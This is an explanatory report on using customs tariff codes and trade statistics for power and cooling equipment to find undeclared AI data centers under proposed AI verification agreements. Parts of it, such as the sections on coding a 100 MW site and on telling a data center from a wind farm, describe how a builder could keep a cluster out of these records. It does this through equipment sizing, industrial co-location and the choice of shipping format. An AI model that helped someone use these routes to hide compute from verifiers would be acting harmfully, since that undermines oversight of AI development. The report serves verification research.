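# Customs and trade statistics on electrical and cooling equipment as evidence of undeclared AI data centers

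## Trade records and the search for undeclared data centers

Trade statistics are government counts of the goods that cross a country's borders, sorted by product, partner country and date. Since about 2023, researchers who study how states could check one another's compliance with AI agreements have suggested using customs and procurement records to find unreported AI clusters. An AI cluster is a large group of AI chips running together at one site with its own power and cooling plant. An undeclared build is a cluster that its owner or host state has not reported to those entitled to know about it.

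Most of these suggestions concern the chips, but a cluster also needs transformers, switchgear, cooling equipment and sometimes its own power station. Much of this equipment is imported, which leaves a customs record. That record is hard to use because it loses detail at every step between the port and the published table, and because steel mills, hospitals and power companies buy the same machines.

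### The equipment in a 100-megawatt site

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) describes the steps that lower the voltage of electricity on its way to a data center in the United States. Transmission lines run at 115 to 765 kilovolts and carry from tens of megawatts (MW) to about a gigawatt. Substation transformers lower the voltage to between 4 and 35 kilovolts. A distribution substation typically serves several neighborhoods and handles 10 to 100 MW, so a 100 MW data center would use the full capacity of a large one, and a site of this size usually gets its own substation. Switchgear, the breakers and switches that distribute power and cut off faults, then splits the supply among separate circuits, or feeders. Smaller transformers on concrete pads lower the voltage to a few hundred volts for the building. A site can also bypass the grid by burning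 gas in its own turbines or engines, and sites on the grid tend to keep diesel generators for outages.

Engineers rate transformers in kilovolt-amperes (kVA) and megavolt-amperes (MVA), where 1 MVA is 1,000 kVA. Each MVA of capacity can deliver at most 1 MW of real power, so a site must install at least as many MVA of transformer capacity as the megawatts it draws.

The number of chips is harder to estimate. Nvidia's H100, the AI chip this literature uses as its standard unit, is rated at 700 watts, but a server with eight of them is rated at 10.2 kW because processors, memory, fans and power conversion also draw power. Parshall estimates that each chip needs about 1 kW of IT power (the electricity that reaches the computing equipment) in practice. He adds 60 percent for cooling, from a range of 30 to 110 percent. On his figures, a site drawing 100 MW at the meter has about 62 MW of IT power,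 enough for about 62,000 H100s, with a range of 48,000 to 77,000 depending on cooling. The higher counts are more likely because his 60 percent is based on small groups of chips cooled by ordinary air conditioning, and a purpose-built facility should use less power for cooling.

Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of eight proposed AI agreements, says that sites of around 10 MW remove this heat with arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which supply cold water to a building. This equipment is economical only above 5 to 10 MW. Smaller sites use air-cooled chillers with a capacity of a few hundred tons of refrigeration each (one ton is about 3.5 kW of heat). Liquid-cooled chips also need coolant distribution units, cabinets of pumps and heat exchangers.

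| Equipment | Rough amount for a site drawing 100 MW |
|---|---|
| Substation transformers | at least 100 MVA in total, in one or a few large units |
| Switchgear | enough for about 15 typical American feeders, which peak at 6.5 MVA |
| Pad-mounted transformers | at least 34, at 3 MVA each |
| Turbines or engines with generators | 100 MW or more if the site makes all its own power |
| AI servers | about 8,000, with eight H100s in each |
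| Chillers | about 18,000 tons: several dozen air-cooled machines, or fewer large water-cooled ones |

The transformer rows give minimum counts, because operators install spare capacity so that one failure does not stop the chips. The server row will go out of date fastest. By Parshall's figures, Nvidia's liquid-cooled GB200 servers need about 0.66 kW for one H100's worth of computing, roughly half what the H100 needs. The same 100 MW could therefore power the equivalent of 100,000 H100s or more. An analyst who counts transformers can estimate a site's power capacity but has to guess how much computing it supports.

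### From the port to the UN database

Suppose a South Korean factory builds a 100 MVA transformer, and a trading company in Singapore takes delivery and resells it to a buyer in Malaysia. (The case and its figures are imaginary.) When the transformer arrives in Malaysia, the importer or its broker files a customs declaration. The declaration names the buyer and seller, describes the goods, and gives a product code, country of origin, value, weight, number of units and date.

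Customs product codes come from the Harmonized System (HS), a product list maintained by the World Customs Organization and used by nearly all countries. The first two digits of a code identify the chapter, the first four the heading, and all six the subheading. Chapter 85 covers electrical machinery, heading 8504 includes transformers, and subheading 8504.23 covers liquid-filled transformers above 10,000 kVA. Countries can add their own digits after the sixth, so national trade statistics can be more detailed than international ones. The HS classifies all internationally traded goods into fewer than 6,000 subheadings. The next edition, which enters into force on 1 January 2028, will have 5,852, according to the World Customs Organization's *HS 2028 Amendments* (2026). The changes that the organization highlights concern vaccines, medical supplies, dietary supplements and plastic waste, not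 power or cooling equipment for data centers.

Malaysia's statistical office then adds the declaration to all the others with the same code, partner and month, which removes the names and the description. The national table might show only a single row: imports, 8504.23, South Korea, March, 7 units, 900 tonnes, $38 million. Six of the seven transformers may be going to the national grid, but the row doesn't show that the seventh is going somewhere else. The office sends its figures to the United Nations, which publishes them at the six-digit level in Comtrade, its international trade database.

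The recorded value of a shipment depends on whether the exporting or the importing country reports it. Under the UN's recommendations, which UN Comtrade summarizes, exporting countries report "free on board" (FOB) values, which cover the price of the goods and the cost of getting them to the exporter's border. Importing countries report "cost, insurance and freight" (CIF) values, which also include the cost of the journey to the importer's border. If the transformer is worth $5.1 million at the Korean dock and the voyage costs $400,000, Korea records an export of $5.1 million and Malaysia records an import of $5.5 million, even before the trader's markup. The two figures differ by 8 percent, although both are correct.

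For imports, the UN recommends recording the country of origin as the partner country. According to an IMF issue paper, national rules of origin generally assign a good to the country that wholly produced it or, if several countries were involved, to the one that substantially transformed it. Resale does not count as substantial transformation, so the transformer's origin remains South Korea. The country of consignment, from which the goods were dispatched, is a separate field. Here it is Singapore, because the transformer was resold there before it went on to Malaysia. UN Comtrade lists both fields among the recommendations for imports.

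Exporters, by contrast, record the last destination they know of when the goods leave. If the factory knew only of the Singapore trader, South Korea's statistics will show a transformer going to Singapore while Malaysia's show one coming from South Korea, even though neither country has made a mistake. Analysts who compare importers' and exporters' reports, a method known as mirror statistics, constantly find such mismatches.

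Countries also differ in which goods they count as imports. Under what the UN calls the general trade system, imports include goods that enter customs warehouses and free zones. Under the strict version of the special trade system, imports include only goods that enter the area of free circulation, where the owner may dispose of them without customs restriction. A relaxed version also counts goods that enter industrial free zones. In a country that uses the strict version, a data center inside an industrial free zone could therefore be filled with foreign transformers and chillers that never appear in the import statistics. Anyone searching for a cluster needs to know which system the host country uses before interpreting a low import figure.

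These recommendations date from 2010, and the UN Statistical Commission adopted a successor, *International Merchandise Trade Statistics 2026*, in March 2026. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Towards the new IMTS* (2025) includes an account of the planned changes by the successor's chief editors. Under the draft, countries should use the strict special system only as a last resort and are encouraged to record the country of origin for re-exports, meaning foreign goods that they send on without substantially changing them. The draft also puts more emphasis on the incomplete coverage of customs data alone. These changes would help a search for undeclared data centers once national offices adopt them.

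### What "undeclared" presupposes

A cluster counts as undeclared only if someone has a duty to declare it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme based on such a duty. Organizations that own or use large AI clusters would confidentially report what they own and what they run on it. A verifier would then check that the declared uses comply with the rules and that the declarations are complete, which includes searching for hidden clusters.

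No international agreement in force creates a duty to declare data centers. The eight schemes that Koopmanschap and Barten review are proposals, and only four set a threshold for how much computing would matter. Some domestic laws impose similar duties for other reasons. The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report on their energy performance. But it exempts sites that serve only defense or civil protection, which are the ones a rival state would most want to know about. The search for undeclared data centers is therefore mostly preparation for a possible future agreement.

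How hard the search would be depends on how large a data center must be before that agreement covers it. Parshall uses a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, that would require registration starting at around 16 H100s or their equivalent. Sixteen H100s with cooling draw about 26 kW, roughly as much as twenty American households, which is too little to ever show up in trade statistics. Baker and colleagues have in mind thousands of chips running for months. Two thousand H100s would draw about 3.2 MW on Parshall's assumptions, which one or two large pad-mounted transformers could supply. A 100 MW site is about thirty times bigger, and purchases of high-voltage equipment start to stand out only at around that size.

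The line may well fall over time. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be difficult to exempt even data centers with hundreds or low thousands of chips. Better algorithms get more out of each chip, and distributed training lets a developer spread one large training run over several small sites. Either trend puts the sites inspectors want to find even further below the size that national import totals can reveal.

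### Customs data in the verification proposals

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) contains an early, one-line version of the idea. It lists monitoring the procurement of equipment for building and operating data centers as a way to detect undeclared ones, along with satellite images and challenge inspections of suspect sites. The paper's review of nuclear inspections is more helpful for judging how such monitoring could be used. The International Atomic Energy Agency has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four states. In three of them, Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of the sites mainly or entirely from national intelligence agencies. Its own routine safeguards work did not provide the lead in any of the four. If AI verification went the same way, an odd import figure would be most useful to an agency that already had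 other sources to compare it with.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten methods for detecting unauthorized training runs and data centers. Customs data analysis is one of five that a state could use without the other side's permission. Governments would search import and export records for unexplained movements of "critical hardware, equipment or raw materials." In their example, a region's imports of high-performance AI chips or other critical components jump far beyond what its declared facilities are known to require, which they say "would indicate non-compliance."

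The word "equipment" in the proposal by Wasil and colleagues could include transformers, but the proposal is mainly about chips. The two evasion routes they name, manufacturing chips domestically and using older ones, also concern chips. Their example works much better for chips than for other data center equipment. Because data centers are the main buyers of high-end AI chips, an analyst can compare imports with declared facilities and try to trace the chips those facilities don't account for. To do the same for transformers, the analyst would first have to forecast what the whole national grid will buy.

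Blue Lantern, the precedent they offer, has a similar problem. Under this program, the US State Department checks on commercial arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. Its officers start with a license application that names the buyer and states the intended use, while a row in Comtrade includes neither.

Baker and colleagues are more guarded. They rely mainly on six approaches: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. "Information from data center suppliers" is one of fifteen supplements, all of which are either very limited in scope or clearly possible to evade. Suppliers' public statements or privately disclosed documents could help expose a hidden site, since data centers contain many specialized components besides AI chips. Baker and colleagues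 also see some value in forcing a cheater to take steps to avoid detection, because those steps can create new ways to get caught. Someone who builds underwater to avoid satellites, for example, has to hire one of the few companies that know how, and its employees can talk. The same reasoning applies to a buyer who routes transformers through front companies.

A supplier's files are also much more detailed than trade statistics. The manufacturer of a transformer knows its exact rating, who ordered it and where it was delivered. Verifiers can use customs data instead when the manufacturer will not cooperate or when they do not know whom to ask.

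### Why look at transformers and chillers at all

Records of chips have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company but could place only 15 percent of them in identified facilities. They expect much of the remainder could be traced too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Many of those are probably in ordinary server rooms, but gathering a tenth of the million in one place would require about 160 MW of electrical plant if each chip needs as much power as an H100.

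The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have national authorities compare declared clusters with chip sales records from the previous few years. Equipment records could provide a second check that does not depend on chipmakers' records. The two evasion routes in Wasil and colleagues' proposal, making chips domestically and using old ones, are also much less effective against this check. Domestically made chips still need power and cooling. Old chips need more of both for the same computing, about twice as much in Parshall's comparison of the H100 with its successor, so a state that uses worse hardware to avoid the chip trade has to buy a larger substation.

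Trade records are also useful because large power equipment is harder to smuggle than servers. A smuggler can put a server in a falsely labeled crate, but a 100 MVA transformer weighs around a hundred tonnes and needs a heavy-lift crane and a special trailer. Factories build these transformers to order over many months, and a site needs them before it can switch on its chips. Wasil and colleagues want verification to produce warning signs that are both early and reliable, and power equipment plausibly meets the first requirement.

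Trade records have limited reliability as evidence of undeclared data centers because power grids and other industries need similar equipment. Parshall counts roughly 60,000 distribution substations and more than 200,000 distribution circuits in the United States alone, all of which need transformers and switchgear that eventually have to be replaced. Other industries also draw large, steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten point to 137 American cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, and to smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories.

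Cooling equipment is less useful as evidence in customs records than in satellite images. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a bank of towers beside a small building is a strong hint of a data center. Finding that hint requires an image that shows the towers and the building together, because customs records cover only the towers.

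A builder who hides a cluster at a large refinery or smelter may not need to buy high-voltage transformers, the most conspicuous equipment, because the site already has them. Parshall estimates that 20,000 H100s, drawing about 32 MW, could carry out a very large training run (10^27 operations) in two years, and that around fifty American industrial sites use enough electricity to hide such a load behind their own meters. The cluster's owner would still have to buy chillers and pad-mounted transformers, but in amounts that an industrial site could plausibly order for itself.

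Wasil and colleagues count local manufacture as a weakness of using trade records to track chips, and it is a greater weakness for electrical equipment. Very few countries can make advanced AI chips, but many make transformers, and an undeclared data center built in one of those countries may import no power equipment.

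## Tariff codes for transformers, switchgear, turbines and generators

A country that imports its power equipment records most of it under about two dozen six-digit codes. Each code covers one type of machine within limits of size or voltage, and what an analyst can learn from a published total depends on those limits. The codes exist for customs duties and general trade statistics, and none of them covers only data center equipment.

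Most of the wording in the table comes from Chapter 85, *Electrical Machinery and Equipment and Parts Thereof*, of the American tariff schedule, published by the US International Trade Commission (USITC), in its second revision of 2026. The chapter's transformer limits refer to "power handling capacity." Gas and steam turbines are in Chapter 84 with other machinery. The limits at the six-digit level are the same in every country that uses the Harmonized System. For 8504.34, for example, the American text matches the international text in the World Customs Organization (WCO)'s *Harmonized System* word for word.

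| Subheading | Goods | Limit, in the official wording |
|---|---|---|
| 8504.21 | Liquid-filled transformers | Not exceeding 650 kVA |
| 8504.22 | Liquid-filled transformers | Exceeding 650 kVA but not exceeding 10,000 kVA |
| 8504.23 | Liquid-filled transformers | Exceeding 10,000 kVA |
| 8504.31 | Other transformers, mainly dry-type | Not exceeding 1 kVA |
| 8504.32 | Other transformers, mainly dry-type | Exceeding 1 kVA but not exceeding 16 kVA |
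| 8504.33 | Other transformers, mainly dry-type | Exceeding 16 kVA but not exceeding 500 kVA |
| 8504.34 | Other transformers, mainly dry-type | Exceeding 500 kVA |
| 8504.40 | Static converters | No limit |
| 8535.21 | Automatic circuit breakers above 1,000 V | For a voltage of less than 72.5 kV |
| 8535.29 | Automatic circuit breakers above 1,000 V | Other (72.5 kV and up) |
| 8535.30 | Isolating and make-and-break switches | For a voltage exceeding 1,000 V |
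| 8537.10 | Assembled switchboards, panels and cabinets | For a voltage not exceeding 1,000 V |
| 8537.20 | Assembled switchboards, panels and cabinets | For a voltage exceeding 1,000 V |
| 8411.81 | Gas turbines other than turbojets and turbopropellers | Of a power not exceeding 5,000 kW |
| 8411.82 | Gas turbines other than turbojets and turbopropellers | Of a power exceeding 5,000 kW |
| 8406.81 | Steam turbines, except for ships | Of an output exceeding 40 MW |
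| 8406.82 | Steam turbines, except for ships | Of an output not exceeding 40 MW |
| 8501.64 | AC generators without an engine or turbine | Of an output exceeding 750 kVA |
| 8502.11 | Diesel generating sets | Of an output not exceeding 75 kVA |
| 8502.12 | Diesel generating sets | Of an output exceeding 75 kVA but not exceeding 375 kVA |
| 8502.13 | Diesel generating sets | Of an output exceeding 375 kVA |
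| 8502.20 | Generating sets with spark-ignition engines, which burn gas or gasoline | No limit |
| 8502.31 | Wind-powered generating sets | No limit |
| 8502.39 | Other generating sets | No limit |

Liquid-filled transformers, officially called "liquid dielectric transformers," have their core and windings in a tank of oil or a similar fluid that insulates and cools them. Dry-type transformers use air or resin instead, and builders often choose them for rooms where oil would be a fire risk.

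### What the limits hide

Subheading 8504.23 starts at 10 MVA and has no upper limit, so international statistics count a 12 MVA transformer for a paper mill and a 500 MVA transformer for a national grid as the same product. If a country reports seven imports under this code, they could total 84 MVA if each is 12 MVA, which is too little for one 100 MW site, or 3,500 MVA if each is 500 MVA, which is enough for thirty-five. Declared weight and value narrow the range, but only with assumptions about design and price.

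The next code down, 8504.22, covers transformers from 650 to 10,000 kVA. It includes the 3 MVA pad-mounted transformers that feed a data center's buildings, along with the transformers of wind turbines, shopping centers and medium-sized factories. A site with dry-type transformers indoors will instead appear under 8504.34, which covers dry-type transformers above 500 kVA. Two data centers with the same electrical load can therefore appear under different codes because their engineers made different fire-safety choices.

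The tariff codes divide switchgear by voltage rather than by how much power it can handle. Heading 8535 covers individual devices, such as circuit breakers, for circuits above 1,000 volts, and heading 8536 covers their low-voltage equivalents. Heading 8537 covers boards and cabinets that combine two or more of these devices to control or distribute electricity. A 3.3-kilovolt panel for a water pump and a 35-kilovolt panel for a data center both fall under subheading 8537.20.

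Unit counts don't help much either. The American schedule measures this switchgear only by number of items, and its statistical notes have no rule for counting assemblies, so one importer might declare a row of fifteen connected cabinets as one item and another as fifteen.

Static converters, classified under 8504.40, are the most mixed group. They change the form of an electric current without moving parts, for example from alternating to direct current. The code generally covers uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), the battery-backed equipment that carries a data center's load until its generators start, as well as phone chargers, motor drives and solar farm inverters. Because the international code does not separate converters by size, a large UPS order can easily go unnoticed among shipments of consumer electronics.

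Subheading 8411.82 covers all gas turbines above 5,000 kW (5 MW), from a 6 MW machine to one of several hundred megawatts. Ships and gas pipelines also use turbines of this size. A more serious problem is that the heading depends on how the turbine is imported. A turbine imported by itself belongs in 8411, but one imported with its generator as a complete set generally belongs in 8502. Within 8502.39, USITC has one line for sets "powered by steam turbine" and another for all other sets, so a gas-turbine set would fall into the second, along with hydroelectric sets. An analyst who follows only 8411.82 would miss a site whose supplier ships complete sets, as suppliers of trailer-mounted turbines do.

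Gas-burning piston engines are even harder to identify. Their generating sets share code 8502.20 with small gasoline generators, and the highest American size line within that code starts at 75 kVA. Even the more detailed national statistics therefore put a supermarket's backup generator in the same line as a 10 MW engine for a private power station. Diesel sets are easier to identify because their top international size category starts at 375 kVA, which at least excludes small portable units.

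### What national digits add

The American schedule shows how much national digits can help. For imports, USITC divides 8504.23 into three lines:

- 8504.23.0041, above 10,000 and up to 59,999 kVA
- 8504.23.0045, above 59,999 and up to 100,000 kVA
- 8504.23.0080, above 100,000 kVA

If all seven transformers in the earlier example were in the middle line, their combined capacity would be between 420 and 700 MVA, a much more useful range than 84 to 3,500. The top line covers large power transformers, those above 100 MVA, and still has no upper limit.

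The United States has a separate product list for exports, Schedule B, which is less detailed than the import list for 8504.23. Schedule B has two lines for that code, according to USITC's *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B*, a list of revisions for early 2026. So even within US statistics, an analyst cannot always compare imports and exports at the full ten digits.

Under the same list, American trade data on transformers include their weight, starting with exports in January 2026 and imports in February. Before that, traders declared most transformers by number only, as in the U.S. Census Bureau's 2021 export schedule. They now report the total weight on the transformer's nameplate, which includes the oil, cooling system, core and coils, but not pallets or lifting gear. Large transformers often travel without their oil, so a shipping weight would make them look smaller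 than identical models shipped full. The series is too new to cover transformers that entered the country during the data center construction of 2023 to 2025.

Other new American tariff lines separate out equipment for some of the competing buyers. Since July 2025, USITC has recorded generators for wind-powered sets separately within 8501.64. It divides the remaining generators at 10,000 and 40,000 kVA. The generator for a 50 MW gas turbine therefore falls into the line above 40,000 kVA, which no longer includes wind generators.

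Since February 2026, lithium-ion storage units with a complete housing and a capacity of at least one kilowatt-hour have also had their own tariff line, 8507.60.0030. Data centers use such units, but so do power grids, and the capacity threshold is low enough to include many household batteries.

The most useful change for a search outside the United States may be to the U.S. export schedule. On 1 July 2026, USITC gave "industrial turbines" above 5,000 kW their own line, 8411.82.8010. It defined them as gas turbines for stationary uses, including power generation. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Export Schedule B Changes Effective July 1, 2026* (2026) shows that these turbines previously shared a line with other non-aircraft turbines of that size. Analysts can now see how many stationary turbines American companies send to each country. The count includes turbines for pipeline compressors, which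 are also stationary, but excludes complete generating sets, which are still under 8502.

Each such improvement also interrupts a data series. If imports under the new turbine line jump in its first months, an analyst has no earlier figures for that line to compare them with, and extending the old series requires adding the new lines together. The US tariff schedule also changes often. USITC's *2026 HTS Revision 11* (2026), released on 1 July, was the eleventh numbered revision of the year. Analysts need to search using the version that applied on the date of each shipment.

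The European Union's eight-digit Combined Nomenclature covers export declarations and trade between its members. According to Finnish Customs' *Combined Nomenclature CN*, the EU revises it every year and publishes the next year's version by the end of October. The 2026 revision changed the codes for inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current. The 2025 version had separate codes for inverters above and below 7.5 kVA, according to Celní správa, the Czech customs administration.

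The new codes separate inverters by function. Inverters with maximum power point tracking have the code 8504 40 84. A British government notice, *Inverters with maximum power point tracking functionality (Tariff Notice 2)*, reproduces the EU's explanatory note for this code. The function keeps solar panels at the voltage where they produce the most power. A data center's backup power system does not need it, so the change removes much of the solar trade from the codes where that system might appear. But the new codes no longer divide inverters by size, so inverters of a few kilowatts now share a code with industrial ones.

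Japan does not subdivide the international code for the largest transformers. The Japan Tariff Association's *HS Code 8504.23* has one import line and one export line for everything above 10,000 kVA, so Japanese figures cannot distinguish a 12 MVA transformer from a 500 MVA one.

Malaysia instead divides transformers by voltage. Treayo's *Malaysia HS 850422*, a commercial copy of the tariff, shows five lines within 8504.22, with divisions at 66 and 110 kilovolts on the high-voltage side. These would separate a data center's pad-mounted transformers, which take in less than 35 kilovolts, from small transformers connected directly to the transmission grid, but not from the pad-mounted transformers of a factory or solar farm.

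An analyst cannot convert Malaysia's voltage lines into American capacity lines, or split Japan's single line into either. Comparisons across countries therefore have to use the six-digit codes, with all the ambiguities of the international limits.

Detailed codes are still useful when only one trading partner uses them. If Japan sells transformers to the United States, American import records show their size class even though Japanese export records do not. If the country under suspicion publishes little, an analyst can look for a supplier country with finer export codes and use that country's export records instead. But no second record exists at that level of detail, so an error or a false declaration is harder to notice.

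### Coding the equipment for a 100 MW site

A hypothetical site draws 100 MW from a 138-kilovolt line and imports all its electrical equipment. Its owner buys two 100 MVA substation transformers so that either can carry the full load. The switchgear and pad-mounted transformers are the ones listed earlier for a site this size. For backup, the owner buys fifty 2.5 MVA diesel sets, each supplying about 2 MW. The servers and cooling equipment have codes elsewhere in the tariff.

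| Equipment | HS subheading | US import line | Other main buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 100 MVA substation transformers | 8504.23 | 8504.23.0045 | Utilities, wind and solar farms, steel mills |
| 138 kV circuit breakers | 8535.29 | 8535.29.0040, below 345 kV | Mainly utilities |
| 138 kV isolating switches | 8535.30 | 8535.30.0040 for knife switches, 8535.30.0080 for others | Mainly utilities |
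| Medium-voltage switchgear for about 15 feeders | 8537.20 | 8537.20.0020 | Utilities, factories, wind farms |
| 34 pad-mounted transformers of 3 MVA | 8504.22 | 8504.22.0080, above 2,500 and up to 10,000 kVA | Wind and solar farms, factories |
| Low-voltage switchboards | 8537.10 | 8537.10.9120 | Factories and large buildings of all kinds |
| UPS equipment | 8504.40 | One of several lines, depending on design and use | Hospitals, telephone networks, factories |
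| UPS batteries | 8507.20 if lead-acid, 8507.60 if lithium-ion | 8507.60.0030 for enclosed lithium-ion systems | Telephone networks, grid storage, homes |
| Fifty diesel sets of 2.5 MVA | 8502.13 | 8502.13.0040, above 1,000 kVA | Hospitals, mines, places with unreliable grids |

Small design choices can change which tariff line the equipment falls under. The owner could replace the two 100 MVA transformers with three of 50 MVA and still run the site if one failed. All three would then fall in the lowest American line and resemble equipment for ordinary town substations. Two 120 MVA units would fall in the highest line. At the six-digit level, all three designs are recorded under 8504.23, as two, three and two units respectively.

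The same is true of the smaller transformers. The United States divides 8504.22 at 2,500 kVA, so a design with 40 units of exactly 2.5 MVA would go in the lower line and one with 34 units of 3 MVA in the upper line. An analyst who searched only the upper line would miss the design with 2.5 MVA units.

An owner who generates power on site has more choice over which codes the equipment falls under. Two 50 MW gas turbines shipped separately from their generators add two units to 8411.82 and two to 8501.64. If they ship as complete sets, they add two units to 8502.39 instead. Twenty-five 4 MW turbines, also without generators, would go in 8411.81, below the size limit that most searches for power plants would use. Ten 10 MW gas engines with generators would add ten units to 8502.20. A steam turbine run on the plant's waste heat would probably be below the 40 MW limit and so fall in 8406.82, unless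 it also came as part of a set.

A search therefore has to cover all of these codes together without counting the same capacity twice. For example, a 50 MW turbine and the separate 50 MW generator it drives provide 50 MW of capacity, not 100 MW.

### Telling a data center from a wind farm

Wind farms are the hardest projects to distinguish from data centers in the transformer codes. A 100 MW wind farm with 34 turbines of about 3 MW needs 34 transformers of roughly 3 MVA and about 100 MVA of substation capacity, which is almost exactly what the data center buys. Power in a wind farm flows from many small transformers to a large one, the reverse of a data center, but the tariff codes are the same. The wind farm also needs medium-voltage switchgear and high-voltage breakers.

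Import records for other wind equipment can help show whether transformers are meant for wind farms or data centers. Wind-powered generating sets have their own international subheading, 8502.31, and some countries also record their parts separately. USITC has listed separate import lines for turbine blades and hubs since July 2025, and Celní správa, the Czech customs administration, lists a new EU code for blades in 2026. If transformer and blade imports rise together, wind farms are a likely explanation. If only transformer imports rise, that explanation deserves less weight, unless the country makes its own blades or imported them a year earlier.

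Purchases by utilities and factories are harder to subtract. A power company replacing an old substation buys large transformers and 138-kilovolt breakers but no other conspicuous equipment, and a data center's substation uses the same equipment. A factory may buy everything in the table except the fifty diesel generator sets, and a mine far from the grid may buy those too.

Large diesel generating sets are probably the best single clue among these codes. Wind farms and ordinary substations need few of them, and a hospital needs only a handful, while the site in the example adds fifty units above 1,000 kVA. Together with large transformers and UPS equipment, they form a pattern that few other projects share. However, published totals combine all buyers, so a utility's transformers, a mine's generators and a telephone company's UPS equipment can produce the same pattern without any data center.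 The clue is strongest in a small country with few large projects under way, where an analyst can check most of the alternatives. Even there, an owner who knows that analysts look for diesel sets can use batteries, gas turbines or a second grid connection instead.

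## Tariff codes for cooling equipment

A data center can operate without diesel generators, but it needs cooling. If the host country doesn't make cooling equipment, its import records should contain some trace of the equipment.

A data center's cooling equipment is harder to identify in trade statistics than its transformers. Tariff codes classify transformers by capacity, which at least separates substation units from small pole-mounted ones. Cooling equipment is classified mainly by physical process, and no six-digit code is specific to data center cooling or to the liquid cooling of computers.

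### Where each machine falls

Three tariff headings cover most cooling equipment. Heading 8415 is for air conditioners, meaning machines with a motor-driven fan that change the temperature and humidity of air. Heading 8418 is for refrigerating equipment and heat pumps. Heading 8419 is for non-domestic machinery that treats materials by changing their temperature, including by roasting, distilling, sterilizing or cooling them. Cooling parts attached to a computer can also fall under the headings for computers (8471) and computer parts (8473).

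| Equipment | Usual subheading | Other goods in the same subheading |
|---|---|---|
| Chillers | 8418.69, or 8418.61 for heat pumps | Industrial and food refrigeration, ice-bath coolers |
| Air conditioners with their own compressor | 8415.81 or 8415.82 | Units for shops, offices and factories |
| Air handlers and fan walls that use chilled water | 8415.90 | Parts for every kind of air conditioner |
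| Cooling towers | 8419.89 | Heating and cooling machinery for many industries |
| Coolant distribution units (CDUs) | 8419.89 | The same |
| Heat exchangers shipped separately | 8419.50 | Oil coolers and other industrial heat exchangers |
| Water pumps shipped separately | 8413.70 if centrifugal | Irrigation, sewage and factory pumps |
| Cold plates made to fit a processor | 8473.30 | Computer parts of all kinds |
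| Manifolds shipped separately | Depends on the design; 8481.80 if mainly valves | Taps and valves of all kinds |
| Complete server racks | 8471.50 | Servers and other processing units |

A cold plate is a metal block with channels for coolant that sits on a chip, and a manifold is the set of pipes that carries coolant to the plates in a rack. The rows for cooling towers and pumps are based on the wording of the tariff headings. Most of the others are based on rulings by U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which importers can ask to classify a product before they ship it. A ruling applies only to the product described in the request, but CBP publishes its reasoning, so the rulings are a good guide to how it would classify similar products.

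In ruling N353001, *The tariff classification of a chiller from Canada* (2025), CBP placed a modular chiller in 8418.69. HMRC, the British tax authority, gave the same six-digit code to a machine that cools the water in an ice bath (*Information for ruling 600013454*, 2025). A published total for 8418.69 can therefore include both the main cooling plant of a data center and equipment for a spa.

The digits that countries add to the six-digit HS code sometimes identify chillers separately. Japan's export list has a line for "liquid chilling units," which exporters report by number and weight, according to the Japan Tariff Association's *HS Code 8418.61*. This line falls under 8418.61, the subheading for heat pumps, but CBP put the Canadian chiller in 8418.69. An analyst adding up chillers from several countries needs to check both subheadings.

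Where the tariff divides cooling equipment by size, the limits are too low to distinguish data center equipment. A 2024 copy of the American schedule on HTS Hub, a tariff lookup site, divides self-contained reversible air conditioners at 17.58 kW, or about five tons of refrigeration. The category above that limit therefore includes both a shop's rooftop unit and the largest units sold.

The American schedule separates heat exchangers by type of construction. CBP placed brazed aluminum plate-fin exchangers in 8419.50.1000 in ruling N333169, *The tariff classification of cooler assemblies from China* (2023). It placed a hydraulics company's products in 8419.50.5000, the line for other heat exchangers, in ruling N309016, *The tariff classification of incomplete heat exchange coolers from China* (2020). Neither line shows what the exchanger will cool.

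### The Fujitsu case

In a dispute over a mainframe that Fujitsu imported in the 1990s, American courts ruled that the mainframe's CDU should not be classified with computers. Judge Gregory Carman (2004), in *Fujitsu America, Inc. v. United States*, had to classify the CDU of the Amdahl 5995M. It pumped deionized water through hoses to the mainframe, where the water absorbed heat from densely packed chips. When the water returned to the CDU, fans blew the heat into the room. The CDU had its own microprocessor, which exchanged signals with the mainframe. It worked only with that mainframe, which could not run without it.

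Fujitsu had declared some of these CDUs as computer units under heading 8471 and others as computer parts under heading 8473, both duty-free. The customs service reclassified them under heading 8419 and charged a 4.2 percent duty.

Both sides agreed that heading 8471 described the CDU, but they disagreed about whether heading 8419 also did. Under Note 2 to Chapter 84, a machine described by both a heading from 8401 to 8424 and a heading from 8425 to 8480 belongs in the first group. So if 8419 describes a cooling unit, it takes priority over 8471, however closely the unit is tied to a computer.

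Fujitsu gave four reasons why 8419 did not fit:

- The CDU had no refrigeration equipment, so it could not chill water.
- It did not "treat" any material, because the chips and the water kept the same physical and chemical properties.
- Getting rid of heat was too passive to count as a process.
- The CDU's purpose was to keep the chips' temperature steady, whereas the heading requires a change of temperature.

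Carman rejected all four. He relied partly on the Explanatory Notes, the official international commentary on the tariff, under which a "simple change of temperature" is enough, and the coolant lowered the temperature of the chips. He also rejected classifying the CDU as a computer part, because of Note 2 and an American rule that a general provision for parts does not override a specific provision for the article.

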